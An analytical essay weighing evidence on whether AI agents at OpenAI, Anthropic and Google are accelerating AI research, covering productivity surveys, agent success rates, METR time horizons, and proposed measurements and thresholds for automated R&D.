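1. AI improves through better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each normally supplies half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate. To double the total, algorithms must then improve three times as fast, because 3 × ½ + ½ = 2.
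2. Better algorithms come from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments hasn't changed, the pace of discovery varies with the square root of labour. Tripling that pace takes nine times as much labour.
3. Faster discovery uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more labour to keep up the new pace.

The equal split in the first step is only an illustration. Cotra allows for algorithms improving two to three times as fast, which implies four to nine times as much labour at the start. She guesses that the multiple needed today is around ten.

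Cotra says this result agrees surprisingly well with the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported. The agreement would be more convincing if the staff's estimate were more reliable. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the whole doubling, which is the point in dispute. If AI makes researchers only three times as productive, then by the same formula algorithms improve about 1.7 times as fast and total progress rises to about 1.4 times its old pace, so something else would have to explain the rest of the doubling.

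A survey at OpenAI points to a smaller benefit. The company asked research staff how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and, separately, how much of its compute. The median answers were 40 per cent of headcount and 30 per cent of compute, according to OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*.

If a team's output were proportional to its size, the agents would have to make the remaining members about 1.67 times as productive to make up for losing 40 per cent of the team (0.6 × 1.67 ≈ 1). Someone who believed in a tenfold gain should be willing to give up as much as 90 per cent of the team. The answers are hypothetical, and people may be reluctant to give up colleagues even hypothetically, so 1.67 is probably too low. But 1.67 is hard to reconcile with a figure of 12, unless Anthropic's agents are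 far more useful than OpenAI's.

### What OpenAI's agents can do alone

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

According to the November report, the agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The October figures vary widely with the kind of work.

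| Kind of work | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models for users | 25% |

OpenAI warned that part of the rise in agents' success rate may come from changes in the tasks that researchers give them. Suppose agents always complete 80 per cent of easy tasks and 20 per cent of hard ones. If easy tasks grow from 5 per cent of the total to 43 per cent, the overall success rate doubles from 23 to 46 per cent, even though the agents have not improved. Changes in the tasks could also hide improvement, because researchers may trust better agents with harder work. To measure how much the agents have improved, the company would have to give old and new agents the same tasks.

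Carrying out a task is also different from having the idea for it. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September. Researchers who worked on the first stage of training for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that one of them credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea himself but got it to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and in safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

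These people recall AI as an occasional contributor. Their recollections are the most direct evidence on Klainerman's question about new concepts, though people may find it hard to say where an idea came from. OpenAI's researchers also complained that agents lacked "research taste" and produced poor work that needed close checking.

An outside test in July 2026 found a similar weakness. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from other scientists' unpublished work. The agents managed the engineering, but those scientists rejected both resulting papers. Two papers are a very small sample, and the companies have released better models since. But the design is good because the agents couldn't have read the answers and the judges knew the subject thoroughly.

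### Naam's objection

Naam believes the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete with a given reliability. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks of about four hours with 80 per cent reliability in early 2026. Naam calculates that agents reach the same reliability on tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, based on the companies' data about their own research.

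The OpenAI figure is compatible with a 46 per cent success rate on tasks of two to four hours. Doubling the task length cut the success rate only from 46 to 35 per cent. If the success rate follows the S-shaped curve that METR uses for its horizons, and rises just as gradually as tasks get shorter, it reaches 50 per cent at about two hours and 80 per cent at about 15 minutes. An agent can therefore complete some long tasks and still be unreliable on short ones.

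Naam finds that horizons estimated from capability indexes are 33 times as long as the measured ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Some of this gap arises because METR's benchmark times come from generally skilled programmers, while an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would still leave a three- or fourfold gap.

His figures are strong evidence that companies can't yet leave research to their agents, but weaker evidence against METR's finding, because an unreliable agent can still save time. Suppose a task takes a person 180 minutes, and an agent completes it 46 per cent of the time. If the person spends 20 minutes giving instructions and checking the result, and does the task themselves when the agent fails, the average time is 20 + 0.54 × 180, or about 117 minutes, so they work roughly one and a half times as fast.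 If instructions and checking take 90 minutes, the average is about 187 minutes, which is longer than doing the task alone. The benefit depends heavily on how easily people can spot a failure, which may explain why agents do so much better at watching training runs than at writing complex software.

Naam also reports that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, but if the slower growth continued, full automation would come much later than the benchmark charts suggest.

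Rising spending may also explain part of the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs accounts for much of it. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute as a cause, so both findings can be true. Spending can also speed up progress by buying more staff, data and computing power for experiments.

### What companies would need to measure

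On 30 November, AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister that AI could speed up its own development considerably as early as 2027. They acknowledged that much of their evidence came from the companies' own estimates, and that shortages of compute or data could slow progress. The speed matters, according to AISI's primer, because models could become dangerous faster than people can test them or build safeguards.

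Testing is already falling behind AI capabilities. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study of publicly available models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, so tests of public models can miss the models that do most of the research.

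In its November report, OpenAI usefully separates the inputs to research, the research process and the resulting gains in capability. Most published figures describe inputs, such as spending on agents. The following records would be better evidence of whether AI is driving its own development.

- Capability gains alongside all the main inputs, including experiments and staff, so that outsiders could see how much of the acceleration remains unexplained.
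- Success rates on a fixed collection of real research tasks, which would remove the effect of changes in what people delegate.
- The time that people spend correcting and checking agents' work. If it grew as fast as the agents' output, the companies would gain little.
- The origin of the ideas that mattered most to each new model, recorded when somebody first proposes them and not months later.
- The results of trials in which randomly chosen teams work without the newest agents for a few weeks.

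The random trials would give the best evidence of cause, though a company in a close race may not want to slow down its own teams. A less disruptive version would delay access to each new internal model for half the teams, since companies often introduce new tools in stages anyway. Any of these records would need an outside auditor with the right to publish the totals, because METR's experience shows how little the public learns when a company controls what evidence is released.

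### Whether anything has crossed a threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold, which is met when progress is at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. The company said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

That threshold is about the pace of research, while Good's is about the level of intelligence. Reaching it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because in the economists' simple model a loop half as strong as the tipping point already doubles the pace.

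Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI research will be fully automated sooner than he had expected, but as only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate into an intelligence explosion. The findings count against the strictest view of the compute bottleneck, an elasticity of 0.5. If AI labour caused Anthropic's acceleration, the company has probably already reached the twofold ceiling that this view implies. Davidson still thinks a shortage of compute could slow progress later.

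The share of tasks led by Claude rose from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months, but steady improvement can produce a rise this rapid. If most tasks are of middling difficulty, a model that improves at a constant rate will lead almost none of them at first, then take over many in quick succession, then the hardest ones more slowly. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who extrapolates Anthropic's data to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. This assumes that models will take over the last tasks as quickly as the earlier ones. Choosing which ideas to pursue is likely to be among the last, and the companies have published almost no measurements of how well their models do it.

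The record so far fits gradual delegation better than a threshold. AI took over a growing share of the coding, then began to run and analyse experiments, and has recently contributed a few ideas, while people have kept control of the research programme. Anthropic's pace changed around October 2025, but one change in a trend line based on a single company's models doesn't show that the pace will keep rising. The data also don't rule out a sudden change later, if judging ideas turns out to be the last kind of work that needs people. One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people's remaining advantage in choosing ideas would last long.
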